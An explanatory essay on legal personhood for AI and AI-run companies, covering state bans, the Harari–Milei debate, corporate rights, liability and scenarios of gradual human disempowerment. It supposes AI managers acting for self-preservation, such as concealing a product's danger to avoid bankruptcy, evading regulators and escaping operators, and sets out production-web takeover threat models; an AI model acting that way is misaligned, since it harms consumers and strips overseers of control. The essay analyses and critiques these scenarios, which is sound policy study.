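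Ohio's House Bill 469 is much more detailed. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, sets out its terms for the state's legislators.

| | Idaho | Utah | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted in 2022 | Enacted in 2024 | Proposed; in a House committee in April 2026 |
| Can an AI be a legal person? | No | No, and government bodies may not recognise one | No |
| Can an AI own property? | No separate rule | No separate rule | No; its assets belong to the person responsible for it |
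| Can an AI manage a company? | No rule | No rule | No; the appointment is void |
| Who pays for harm? | No rule | No rule | The user or owner, or the developer or manufacturer if a defect caused it |

Legislators in Ohio (House Bill 469), Missouri and Oklahoma have proposed bans on legal personhood for AI, but Liebman's April 2026 article identifies only Idaho's and Utah's bans as enacted.

Neither enacted law would stop an AI from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. Linda Halsey, in an article Liebman cites, nevertheless sees a conflict and argues that Idaho should repeal its ban. Utah's wording is somewhat broader than Idaho's because it forbids officials to recognise AI personhood as well as to grant it. An AI that became a legal person elsewhere therefore could not rely on that status in a Utah court.

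Ohio's bill is also aimed at companies, and its sponsor, Representative Claggett, shares the worry of Bryson and colleagues. He told Route Fifty (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025) that courts must be able to blame a human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill's ban on marrying an AI attracted most of the attention. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that Claggett wants this ban to keep AI from gaining a spouse's legal powers, such as making financial and medical decisions.

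If the ban on AI managers makes an AI's appointment void, a company that regrets a contract with a supplier could argue that nobody with authority signed it, leaving the supplier worse off than without the ban. A court could prevent this by treating the AI as a tool and its orders as the company's own. It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to a company formed in Delaware, since states normally apply the law of the place where a company registered to decide who may run it.

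To hold a parent company liable, a claimant would have to prove that someone deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure hid or deflected liability, or that the parent directly controlled the AI while sheltering behind other companies. An owner who was merely careless about funding might escape liability. But the bill also bars companies from using their usual exemptions to evade responsibility for direct harm by AI, and a court could read that provision more favorably to claimants.

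### Harari and Milei on AI-run companies

Yuval Noah Harari's *Financial Times* article of 8 June 2026 argued against giving AI agents legal personhood, although under Milei's plan the legal person would be the company. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* reproduces much of the article in Spanish. Harari compares personhood to a general-purpose key that would let AI into financial, economic and political systems. A company run by AI could hire staff, bring lawsuits and donate to election campaigns with no human responsible. He expects such companies to be very good at finding loopholes and hard to deter, because an AI has no reason to fear prison. An AI facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to survive, because bankruptcy would end its existence.

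Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company for helping make Amsterdam a financial centre. Harari answers that the company also burned down Jayakarta, in present-day Indonesia, in 1619 and ruled an Asian empire from the city it built there. He warns that AI companies could end up, in effect, governing Argentina's population.

Milei (2026) replied through the president's office on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies*. He argues that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, being able to identify the assets behind them matters more. He says these companies would face "the same penalties and sanctions" as others, and could be dissolved, be held liable or have their assets attached.

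This is a good answer to the claim that an AI-run company would be beyond the reach of the law, and Delaware's sponsors make much the same case. But a company's assets can be identifiable and still not cover its debts. If it has $10,000 and owes $1 million, its unpaid suppliers and other creditors can collect at most $10,000 between them.

Milei argues that Harari contradicts himself on deterrence. Harari says that punishment cannot control an AI, but also that an AI would treat bankruptcy as death. If an AI did see bankruptcy that way, Milei replies, it would be more careful than a human executive, who risks only prison.

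The two claims are compatible, because the threat of bankruptcy works well only while a company expects to survive. Suppose a company learns that its product is dangerous. A recall would certainly bankrupt it, but concealing the danger would give it a 30 per cent chance of survival. An AI that cared only about the company's survival would conceal the danger, since no further fine could make its position worse. A human director might order the recall to stay out of prison. Milei's argument therefore holds only for a healthy company, and deterrence is often most needed when a company is in serious trouble. Both men are guessing about how an AI manager would behave.

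Milei replies that governments are a greater danger to freedom than companies, which have to compete, and that AI will lower the cost of starting a business and so produce many small firms. He does not mention campaign donations. A thousand small firms would also spread power less than he suggests if copies of one AI agent ran them all. His answer on the Dutch East India Company is better. The Dutch state gave that company the power to administer territory, wage war and make treaties, and nobody proposes to give an AI-run company any of these powers.

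Harari's comparison with a key overstates what the law must grant. Argentina's Congress could let AI-run companies trade and forbid them to donate. It would be harder to stop them from buying influence in other ways, such as hiring lobbyists or buying a newspaper.

### Would AI-run companies inherit constitutional rights?

In the United States, a legislature might not be able to withhold political rights from AI-run companies, because the Supreme Court has extended several constitutional protections to corporations and an ordinary statute cannot take them away.

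In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the first of the leading cases, the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not take control of a college by rewriting its charter, because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Many states responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted. A state that had reserved this power could therefore probably change the terms on which it had authorised AI-run companies.

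*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) was a tax dispute that the Court decided on a narrow point about fences. According to the court reporter's introductory note, the Chief Justice said the justices all agreed that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws, applied to corporations. Later courts treated this as settled, although the opinion contained no reasoning on the point. An AI-run company could rely on the rule like any other corporation, and nothing in the case suggests that a judge should ask who manages it.

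The Court has explained its reasoning in cases since 2010, and only some of that reasoning could apply to AI. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it struck down limits on what corporations may spend on political speech independently of a candidate. The Court argued that a corporation is an association of citizens, who keep their right to speak when they act together. That argument would not help a company with no members. The Court also argued that the public is entitled to hear political speech whether or not the speaker is a corporation, which could cover an advertisement that an AI wrote and paid for. Federal law still forbids corporations to give money directly to candidates, so the donations that worry Harari are easier to prevent than independent spending.

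*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) allowed a family-owned chain of craft shops to refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The decision interpreted a federal statute on religious freedom, which Congress could amend, and did not create a constitutional right. The majority explained that the law extends rights to corporations to protect the people connected with them, and that corporations "cannot do anything at all" apart from the human beings who own, run and work for them. An ownerless company run by an AI could do a great deal without any such people.

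Whether an AI-run company would have these rights therefore depends heavily on whether it has owners. If Mike replaced himself as chief executive with an AI agent, his pizza company would almost certainly keep all its current rights, because his money and opinions would still be at stake. An ownerless company would have almost no claim to religious freedom. It would have a strong claim to fair treatment by the courts before a state took its property, because courts have long applied that protection to corporations themselves. Its right to political speech is the hardest to predict, because it would depend on whether judges emphasised the speaker or the audience.

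Corporations do not have every constitutional right. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court refused to let them claim the privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors could presumably demand an AI-run company's logs. Reyes's proposal to give autonomous businesses no political rights would be easiest to defend for companies that no one owns. As a precaution, a legislature could require every AI-run company to have human owners, but the company could then assert those owners' rights.

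### Making people pay without a new legal person

Opponents of AI personhood mostly want to extend rules that already make one person legally responsible for another, or for a dangerous thing. Agency law determines when one person's acts bind someone else. An AI is not a person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense, but a court can reach the same result by treating the AI's orders as orders from the business that deployed it. If a business tells suppliers to deal with its AI, and the AI orders $40,000 of packaging, the business should have to pay even if the order exceeded a spending limit that the suppliers didn't know about.

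The same idea can cover injuries. The New Technologies Formation gives the example of a hospital whose surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would be liable as the employer. The experts recommend extending that rule to machines that do the work of staff, so that a patient's compensation does not depend on whether a person or a machine performed the surgery.

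For riskier uses, the experts propose strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk and benefits from the activity. A self-driving car may have two operators, because the owner chooses the destination and the producer supplies the software that chooses the route and speed. The experts would make whichever has more control liable. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution would instead let the victim claim the whole amount from either operator, and the two could then divide the cost. Parliament's version is better for victims, who would not have to investigate how the software works. But an owner might have to pay first for a producer's mistake and recover the money later.

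Strict liability establishes who owes the money, but that person may not have it. Suppose an LLC with $50,000 operates a drone that causes a $2 million injury. Strict liability makes the claim easier to prove, but the victim still collects only $50,000. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for victims of uninsured robots. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more for dangerous systems, although they might price the risk badly at first because they would have few past claims to go on.

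The same resolution proposed a register linking each robot's number to details of its fund, the people who contributed to it and any limit on liability. A supplier could check a similar register of AI agents before accepting an order. Combined with insurance, the register would give outsiders a name and a source of money, the main things they gain from dealing with a registered company.

An agent that had escaped its operator would probably not be on the register, or would be using someone else's number. Suppliers and banks could refuse to deal with agents they could not verify, but an injured pedestrian has no such choice and would need the fund. If the fund pays, it matters little to the pedestrian whether the law calls the agent a person, but it matters more to prosecutors, because they can charge a named operator.

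## The argument that an economy of AI-run companies would resemble a biosphere

Charging a named operator deals with one bad company at a time. Some writers worry about what would happen if AI ran most companies, even if each company had an owner on file and paid its debts. Nobody directs an economy as a whole, but people influence it through the roles they play in it, and AI agents might take over those roles. According to the biosphere argument, such an economy would work like an ecosystem, in that people could change its conditions, as they can by damming a river or draining a marsh, but could not tell it what to do.

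The argument has no standard statement. Several authors, most of whom were not writing about company law, have supplied its premises:

1. A firm is a hierarchy, in which orders pass down from a centre and reports pass up to it, but the economy that connects firms is not. Mike can tell his cook to make fewer pizzas, but he can't tell the mill to grind less flour. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, use the term "spontaneous order" for a patterned system that develops without deliberate design, and they study markets as one kind.
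2. People influence the economy anyway, because they own firms, manage them, work for them and buy from them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Ascended Economy?*, illustrates this with a company that makes car batteries.
3. AI-run companies could fill all of those roles. Scott Alexander's example continues until they do.
4. Companies that gain resources persist, whatever they use the resources for. Miller and Drexler treat net worth as a rough measure of how much a market participant can do.
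5. Control would then mean changing conditions instead of giving orders. The geologist Peter Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, comes closest to this when he writes that people should abandon the idea of controlling the worldwide system of technology and compromise with it.

Almost everyone would agree that no one commands a market economy. It is much less clear that people could lose all their roles in it, or that a system based on property law would behave like a biosphere, where organisms eat one another.

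### How a battery company could lose its people

In Scott Alexander's example of a battery company, the people involved want different things. The inventor believes in technology, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but its profits depend on these other purposes.

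The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change raises profits, so the shareholders have reason to approve it. Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the company starts selling its batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every industry did the same, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, and its growth figures would look healthy, even though none of this activity would serve people.

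The later steps are harder than the earlier ones. A company can decide to replace its staff, but it can replace its owners only if they sell. Someone who sells shares to an automated fund can spend the proceeds, so he is still a customer. Scott Alexander suggests that because the first companies had to sell to people and raise money from people, every chain of customers or shareholders ought to end with a human being. He is not certain of this, and adds "(is this right?)" after the point about shareholders.

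He thinks that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine's output could end up far from anything a person wants. If each layer kept 99 per cent of the purpose passed to it and the errors compounded, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive. Real customers complain and change suppliers, which corrects many errors, so they may not compound in this way. But he also mentions a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and it is hard to say which human need that would meet.

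### Would machine-run companies serve people anyway?

The physicist Garrett Lisi's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, written in 2015 for the website Edge's survey on machines that think, accepts most of this argument's premises but welcomes the result. Lisi regards corporations as nonhuman autonomous entities that already have legal rights and that pursue their missions without caring about anyone. He expects their boards, which habitually delegate power, to hand more and more of it to computers. He also expects the first superintelligent machines to be expensive to run, so they will have to earn money, which under the rules of capitalism they can do only by selling things people want. He predicts cheaper goods and more leisure as a result. He is more afraid of superintelligent machines run by governments, which make their own laws and compete by means such as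 taxation and war.

Lisi's optimism depends on someone keeping the rules in place, because a company that can influence legislation can make money in ways other than pleasing its customers. He himself writes that the machines will be motivated to cater to people "at least for a while".

Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, is less hopeful about goals. Governments and corporations were designed to serve people, but they developed goals that never exactly match their designers' intentions. No intelligent chief executive, he writes, believes that his company efficiently maximises the benefit to its shareholders. Yet humanity could not feed seven billion people without such organisations. Hillis expects thinking machines to be similarly useful and to have goals that similarly differ from their designers' intentions, "only more so". His example suggests that imperfect control is survivable,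 although those organisations still needed human staff.

*Is Anyone In Charge Of This Thing?* (Christian, 2015) treats billions of human brains and millions of networked computers as one enormous thinking machine. Christian, a historian, wonders whether anything steers it, and worries most that its parts might pull in different directions until it breaks down. Scott Alexander has nearly the opposite worry, that an economy could hold together very well and expand without limit. A government that prevented breakdowns might make such expansion more likely.

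### Haff's technosphere

Haff calls the worldwide network of people and their artefacts the technosphere. It includes companies, political parties, armies and legal treatises as well as power stations and phones. He considers it a new sphere of the Earth, alongside the atmosphere and the biosphere. In an interview with Erich Hörl, he accepts that people have authority locally but compares them to molecules carried along by a wave. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) summarises the system's behaviour in six rules.

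| Rule | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts | A national rail network cannot itself make one driver slow down; a signal or a supervisor has to |
| Impotence | Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems | A shopper who gives up bank cards makes no visible difference to the card network |
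| Control | A person cannot control a technological system that has more possible behaviours than he has | A supervisor who can only approve or reject cannot fine-tune software that makes thousands of kinds of trade |
| Reciprocity | A person can interact directly only with systems his own size | A passenger complaining about an airline deals with a clerk or a phone app, never the whole airline |
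| Performance | Most people must do at least some tasks that support the technosphere's metabolism, its use of energy and materials | A student attends classes and takes examinations, which helps keep a university going |
| Provision | The technosphere must provide an environment in which most people can survive and function | The university offers the student an education, and may remove her if she misses required examinations |

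Haff himself uses the university as an example in two blog posts, *3.4 The Rule of Performance* and *3.5 The Rule of Provision*. He also describes the technosphere as a deep hierarchy, meaning that its parts sit inside larger parts, as a student belongs to a department and a department to a university. This does not contradict the first premise of the biosphere argument, because nobody at the top issues instructions.

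The rule of control is the most relevant to supervising an AI-run company. It limits how precisely people can steer a complicated system, but it does not show that they can't shut it down. For example, a person with one switch can stop all ten thousand trades a program is making, even though she cannot choose which ones it makes.

Haff explains that provision depends on performance, so the rule of provision requires the technosphere to keep most people alive only while it needs them. Strong thread holds a shirt's buttons in place because the shirt needs them, but a button that cracks and falls off ends up in the rubbish. In *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, Haff writes that the same rules would apply if networks of AI became a major component of the technosphere. If those networks did the work that people do now, the technosphere would no longer need most people, and the rule would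 not protect them. Salib and Goldstein argue similarly from economics that trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell.

### Where politics fits in

In *Fighting the Technosphere, and other Anthropocenic Angsts (A Kitchen Debate)* (2016), Hecht and Edwards disagree about the idea, which one finds inspiring and the other regressive. They set out the objection that Haff describes technology as running itself, with needs and powers of its own, and reduces politics to a game of whack-a-mole. In *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*, Renn accepts that the technosphere organises itself but denies that this makes it permanent, because the structures that hold it together can change gradually or break down. He earlier proposed the name "ergosphere", from the Greek word for work, for a sphere that people can shape through negotiation. In *Humanizing the Technosphere* (2019), Clarke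 argues that Haff never shows that the technosphere has the closed boundary an autonomous system needs, so people remain responsible for what it becomes.

A speaker in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* defends Haff with the example of a power cut. When part of the grid fails, a swarm of people and machines immediately starts repairing it, as if the grid were defending itself. That is a fair description, but the engineers come because a utility pays them, and a government could decide to retire the line instead. The example shows that people usually want the power back on, but not that they have no choice about restoring it.

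Haff's rules are also weaker evidence than they look. He concedes that parts follow the rule of performance by definition, because he counts something as part of a system only if it contributes to what the system does. The rule of impotence concerns most individuals, such as a voter who cannot close a power station alone. A parliament can close one, and is large enough to deal with a utility on roughly equal terms. Haff could answer that parliaments belong to the technosphere too, but this makes little difference for company law, since a parliament could still repeal a companies act.

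In his 2023 account, Haff replies to critics that a detached, physical view shows which human goals are achievable. He suggests a bargain with the technosphere in which people support rising energy use and the energy goes into areas such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. It is unclear who could accept the offer on the technosphere's behalf. In practice, the bargain would presumably consist of ordinary political measures such as taxes, subsidies and licences.

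### Why a market is not a food web

Miller and Drexler compared markets with biological ecosystems to find out which would be the better model for large computer systems that improve without a central designer. They defined an ecosystem as any set of evolving, interacting entities operating within a framework of rules. By that definition an economy is already an ecosystem, and how it behaves depends mostly on the rules.

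Animals eat organisms that resist being eaten, so predators evolve better teeth, prey evolve better armour, and both use up resources in the contest. Plants waste energy in a similar way. Trees grow huge trunks only to reach the light before their neighbours do. If plants cooperated, they could cover the ground with moss or grass and store the energy as sugar or starch. In a market where nobody can take goods by force, a company has to offer something in return, so buyers and sellers look for each other. If markets worked like food chains, Miller and Drexler write, car dealers would get their stock by armed assault on factories in Detroit. Companies in the same industry still compete, but to be better suppliers to everyone else.

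Some sellers in markets cheat by taking money for worthless goods, and Miller and Drexler expect such sellers to do well at first in a new market full of trusting buyers. Wary buyers then do better than trusting ones, and fraud becomes less profitable. Trademarks and published product reviews help, because a seller who cheats one customer risks losing the rest. Few animals have anything comparable, which Miller and Drexler think is one reason cooperation between species is relatively rare.

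Their conclusion applies most fully to an idealised market in which software makes theft impossible, whereas human markets rely on catching thieves afterwards. An economy of AI-run companies would have no commander in either case, but how well courts and police worked would determine whether the companies lived by trade or by something more like predation. A company that stole from its competitors' accounts would be acting like a predator. The trading platforms in the Atlantic are more like the tree trunks, because they break no rules and mostly help one trader get ahead of another.

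Companies also change differently from species. Natural selection tends to eliminate an organism that gets worse for a while, even if its descendants would have reached a much better design. Investors can fund a company through years of losses because they expect it to succeed later. This makes markets faster than biological evolution, and perhaps harder for regulators to keep up with. But it also lets the people who fund companies choose the direction of change, which nobody does in natural selection.

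### A loop of steel and robots

The best-known example of an economy without people may be Scott Alexander's two companies, one of which buys steel to make mining robots while the other buys mining robots to make steel. Each will accept either money or the other's product, if the product's price is low enough. They could trade with each other forever without any human demand, filling the universe with steel and robots.

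The loop can grow only if each robot yields more steel than it contains. Suppose a robot contains one tonne of steel and mines enough ore for three tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then yield 300 tonnes, enough to make 300 robots, so the two companies triple in size each round without any human customers. If each robot yielded only half a tonne, the companies would halve in size each round and soon disappear.

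The loop also needs electricity, spare parts and land with ore in it. The owners of those things will want to be paid, so the two companies must either sell some output for money or bring a power company, a parts maker and a landowner into the loop. A loop that needed nothing from outside might have to be nearly as large as an industrial economy. Scott Alexander says he is nowhere near able to judge whether such a loop could form, but adds that a single one would be enough.

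He also expects a closed loop to arise only by accident, unless a rich eccentric pays for one, because companies exist to satisfy human demand at some level and nobody demands a closed loop. His example of an accident is two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. The programs raised the price but didn't produce any steel, so neither could have expanded as a result. More generally, he expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone has time to build an economy around it. He describes the automated economy as what might follow if that didn't happen.

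Miller and Drexler discuss a loop that did form, in a program called EURISKO. The program, written by the researcher Douglas Lenat, gave processing time to rules of thumb according to how interesting other rules rated them. One rule reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of every rule that scored well. Miller and Drexler propose making each rule pay for processing in a currency that none of them can create. A group of rules that only reward each other would then run out of money unless an outsider paid for something the group does.

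This remedy would not affect the steel loop as long as its companies could pay in goods, because a robot really does produce more steel. A bill that had to be paid in money would affect it, as long as someone could collect the money. For example, a land tax or an annual registration fee, which Delaware already charges its companies, would force the two firms to sell something outside the loop. The buyer might be another AI-run company, so the fee would tie the loop to the rest of the economy but not necessarily to people.

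### The production web and gradual disempowerment

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a much larger loop in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a March 2021 forum post. He tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies supply each other's needs until the group, which Critch calls a "production web", can operate without input from outside companies.

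Competition drives the process. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. If owners shut a company down, a competitor takes its customers. Critch calls the process "agent-agnostic" because the outcome does not depend on which companies take part. The danger would come if the web of companies used up something that people need and machines do not, such as farmland or drinking water.

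A good reply is that a company faithfully serving its shareholders can also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as the others, then use its profits as the shareholders wish. If the shareholders are people who want to keep drinking water, it isn't obvious why the company would act against their interests. So automation and competition alone would not produce the disaster. Either the companies must also stop serving their owners, or the damage must fall on someone else. The second possibility is familiar, because a chemical plant can serve its shareholders well while it poisons a town downstream. People who own no shares would be most at risk and would depend on environmental law for protection.

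Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where companies are only one part of the problem. They argue that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale. Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in capability or openly hostile AI. They call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation, and measures to strengthen human influence as well as limit AI's.

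*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to harm. AI becomes capable enough for wide use, companies replace their workers with it, and people without wages can no longer afford what they need to live. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the prevention would have to come from society managing how companies adopt AI and making sure people's needs are met.

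This route removes people as both workers and customers, because someone who loses a wage also has less to spend. It need not remove them as owners. Scott Alexander suggests that governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. The dividends would let people remain customers, and if the shares carried votes, people would also keep some say over the companies. He thinks this would be a very good outcome, at least for a time, but he doubts that shareholders could control companies much more intelligent than they are.

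One of the few direct critiques, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines two gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues'. It argues that such accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption deserves more defence than it usually gets. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to interrupt the process, and unemployed people can still vote. But each step might be small and profitable enough that it never decided an election, and stopping could be expensive by the time the losses were obvious.

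### Companies need the law

Unlike predation or photosynthesis, an AI-run company's control of a mine depends on legal arrangements that a legislature can change. These include a land registry, courts that will remove trespassers, and the company's own entry in a register. A legislature could, for example, require every company to have a human owner, or tell courts not to enforce contracts made by companies that lack one.

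The biosphere argument tends to leave out the power of courts to give orders to individual companies, even if nobody can give orders to a whole economy. A court can order a firm to sell a mine by a set date, freeze its bank account if it refuses, and dissolve it if it still refuses. Nobody can give a species orders like these. The ecological comparison therefore covers a government's power to change the general conditions in which companies operate, but not its power to act against particular offenders.

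That power could weaken in several ways. LoPucki's concern about companies that register wherever the rules are loosest applies here too. Scott Alexander points out that companies already look for loopholes in regulations or take over the regulators, and he expects automated companies to do it better. People might also come to depend on the companies. A court can easily dissolve one steel firm among fifty, but it would hesitate to dissolve the system that delivers a city's food, even if the system had broken the law. The dependence of companies on law is thus a strong objection to the biosphere argument while people staff the courts and can manage without any particular company, and a weaker one later. (The comparison would fail for a different reason if AI made it easier to run an economy from one centre, as some people expect.)

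### Does personhood cause the loss of control?

Most of what happens to the battery company requires no change in the law. A robot needs no legal status to assemble batteries, and software can run the business or place its orders while a human director signs the forms. People could lose a great deal of influence even in a country that banned AI personhood and had no ownerless companies.

A business can even operate without a company. Scott Alexander imagines a government that bans Uber, after which someone writes a ride-sharing app that takes payment in Bitcoin. The app keeps a small part of each fare and offers it to anyone who supplies the computing power to run it. Police could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. The example works because the drivers own the cars. Without legal status, the app could not own a fleet or sue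 a driver who kept the fares, so the growth of such a business is limited by the property other people supply.

Ownership is the role that AI could not easily fill without help from the law, because an owner has to be a legal person. People therefore stay at the end of each chain of shareholders unless the law recognises either an AI person or a company that no one owns. Bayern's two LLCs own each other, much as the steel and robot companies trade with each other. If courts accept this arrangement, Scott Alexander's reassurance that humans are always the shareholders of last resort is wrong. Delaware's draft rules out such pairs, but only for its new form of company.

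An ownerless company could also accumulate wealth faster than people usually do, because it pays no dividends and can reinvest everything. Scott Alexander considers a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. If such bodies held 0.1 per cent of the money, he thinks, the other 99.9 per cent would still serve people. That share could grow, however. If ownerless companies started with 0.1 per cent of all wealth and grew by 5 per cent a year, while everyone else's wealth grew by 3 per cent because people spend some of their income, the companies would own half of everything after about 360 years. If they grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 105 years.

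These periods are long enough for a legislature to notice the growth of ownerless companies. An annual tax of 2 per cent on these companies' assets would reduce their growth from 5 per cent to 2.9 per cent, and their share would slowly shrink. If they grew at 10 per cent, the same tax would slow the rise in their share but not stop it.

Personhood therefore seems to speed up a loss of control that could happen without it, and to make that loss harder to reverse. How strong this effect is depends on whether human owners act. A shareholder who never reads a report has almost no influence over an AI manager, but she can still sell her shares, vote to dismiss the manager, or join with others to sue. Requiring human owners would not stop the battery company from replacing its staff, but someone would still have the legal power to have that decision reversed.

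## Whether AI systems are enough like corporations

Proposals to give AI a company's rights assume that the two are similar enough for the same rules to work. They need not be alike in every way, since a newborn child and a company are both legal persons and have very little in common. But the comparison fails where a rule relies on a feature of companies that AI systems lack, such as human owners.

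| Feature | Companies | AI systems | Does the law depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way of making decisions | Yes, through a board and officers | Yes, without any staff | Yes, for any legal person that trades |
| Assets | Yes, once someone puts money in | Only if the law allows it | Yes, for paying debts and damages |
| Someone to punish | Managers, and the company itself through fines | Uncertain | Mainly for crimes and deliberate wrongs |
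| Human members | Nearly always | No | Not for legal personhood itself, but for much of what restrains companies |
| A stable identity | Yes, through registration | No | Yes, for every claim and penalty |

### Companies as agents made of people

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) argues that people who fear a takeover by intelligent machines have overlooked the artificial agents they already live with. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Kuipers, a computer scientist, thinks a large corporation fits this definition. It has goals and makes plans. Most of its knowledge is in the minds and skills of its staff, and the rest is in databases and reports. When an employee makes a proposal, colleagues check it against the corporation's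 goals before anyone acts on it, which Kuipers counts as a form of inference.

Kuipers also points out that Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs were the same agent. Mike's pizza company could not do that to Mike, and Kuipers accepts that a tiny corporation is effectively the same agent as the people who created it.

The philosopher Christian List makes a similar comparison in his 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. In List's view, an agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both. His earlier work with Philip Pettit explains how a company can meet these requirements in its own right. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is growing and the company can afford it. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks demand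 is growing but the company cannot afford the factory. The third thinks the company can afford it but demand is not growing. The directors accept each condition by two to one, but would reject the factory by two to one if they voted on it directly.

To avoid contradicting itself, the board needs a rule, such as voting on the conditions and accepting the conclusion that follows. Under that rule, the company builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose. The decision comes from the company's procedure, and nobody could work it out by asking each director whether to build the factory.

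An AI system can meet List's conditions more directly, because it has no members whose opinions it must combine. (A group of AI agents working together might have the same difficulty as the board.) On his account, however, an agent is responsible for what it does only if it can make moral judgements, has the relevant information and controls the choice.

The law does not require every legal person to make decisions. An unsold shelf company makes none, and neither does the Whanganui River, which is a legal person under New Zealand law. But a legal person that trades needs a way to enter into contracts, and AI systems closely resemble companies in this respect.

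### Assets and Solum's trustee

In his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the law professor Lawrence Solum tested AI personhood by asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee, the legal owner of property that it must manage for someone else's benefit. Solum imagined software taking over the role in stages. At first a program advises a human trustee on investments. Later the trustee approves whatever it recommends. Eventually someone setting up a trust leaves the human out, which saves the trustee's fee and removes the risk of embezzlement. Chesterman (2020) calls Solum's article seminal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*.

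One of the two main objections Solum considered concerns responsibility. If a human trustee manages the property badly, the beneficiaries can sue the trustee personally, but an AI trustee would have no money of its own to pay them. Solum's answer was insurance, which the trust could pay for with what it saves on a human trustee's fee, provided an insurer was willing to price the risk.

The other objection concerns judgement. A program might follow its instructions perfectly and still fail when something unforeseen happens or when it has to make a moral or legal choice. Solum proposed starting with simple trusts that leave the trustee little discretion, and having a human take over if a hard question came up. This objection has weakened since 1992, because current AI systems routinely deal with situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Tests could show whether they do so well enough to look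 after an orphan's inheritance. The objection about responsibility is as strong as it was, because better software does not give the trustee money to pay damages.

AI systems own no assets, but this difference from companies is superficial. A company also owns nothing until someone funds it, and a legislature could let an AI system hold property in the same way. Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?*, notes that an AI system with its own assets would give victims an obvious source of compensation.

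### Four reasons to punish

Chesterman asks what punishment is for. Courts usually punish wrongdoers to give them what they deserve, to stop them from offending again, to reform them and to deter others.

Retribution is the easiest aim of punishment to extend to AI, at least symbolically. Fining an AI system, like fining a company, could show that a wrong has consequences even if the system feels nothing. Preventing further offences is also straightforward, since officials can recall a dangerous AI system just as they can withdraw a company's licence or wind it up. But they could recall the system without making it a legal person, as they can put down a vicious dog without convicting it. Reform may even be easier with AI than with people if, as Chesterman suggests, its offences are treated as errors to debug. Debugging requires access to the software, but it doesn't require a change in the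 system's legal status either.

The comparison with companies is weakest on deterrence. Chesterman points out that fines on a company are aimed at its human managers, who might otherwise break the law for their own gain as well as the company's. He thinks a fine would influence an AI system only if it were programmed to maximise economic gain. That condition is probably too narrow, because an AI with a different goal, such as finding new drugs, might avoid fines to keep the money it needs for research. Whether AI agents behave this way is an empirical question.

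Companies also face moral pressure outside the courts, through their staff. Kuipers observes that society enforces many moral duties by making people feel ashamed. A company cannot feel shame, so in his view it has no conscience, which is one reason he prefers the term "legal agent" to "legal person". Its staff can feel ashamed, though, and some will refuse an order or report it. A company that replaces all its staff with AI agents loses the people who might do this.

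### The people behind a company's acts

The most serious difference between companies and AI systems is that people carry out everything a company does. Scherer writes that with a company we can always reassure ourselves that "humans are pulling the levers", whereas an AI person could act without anyone directing it. Scherer is unsure whether this difference justifies giving AI systems fewer rights than companies, because they would be harder to hold to account, or more rights, because their independence makes them more like human beings.

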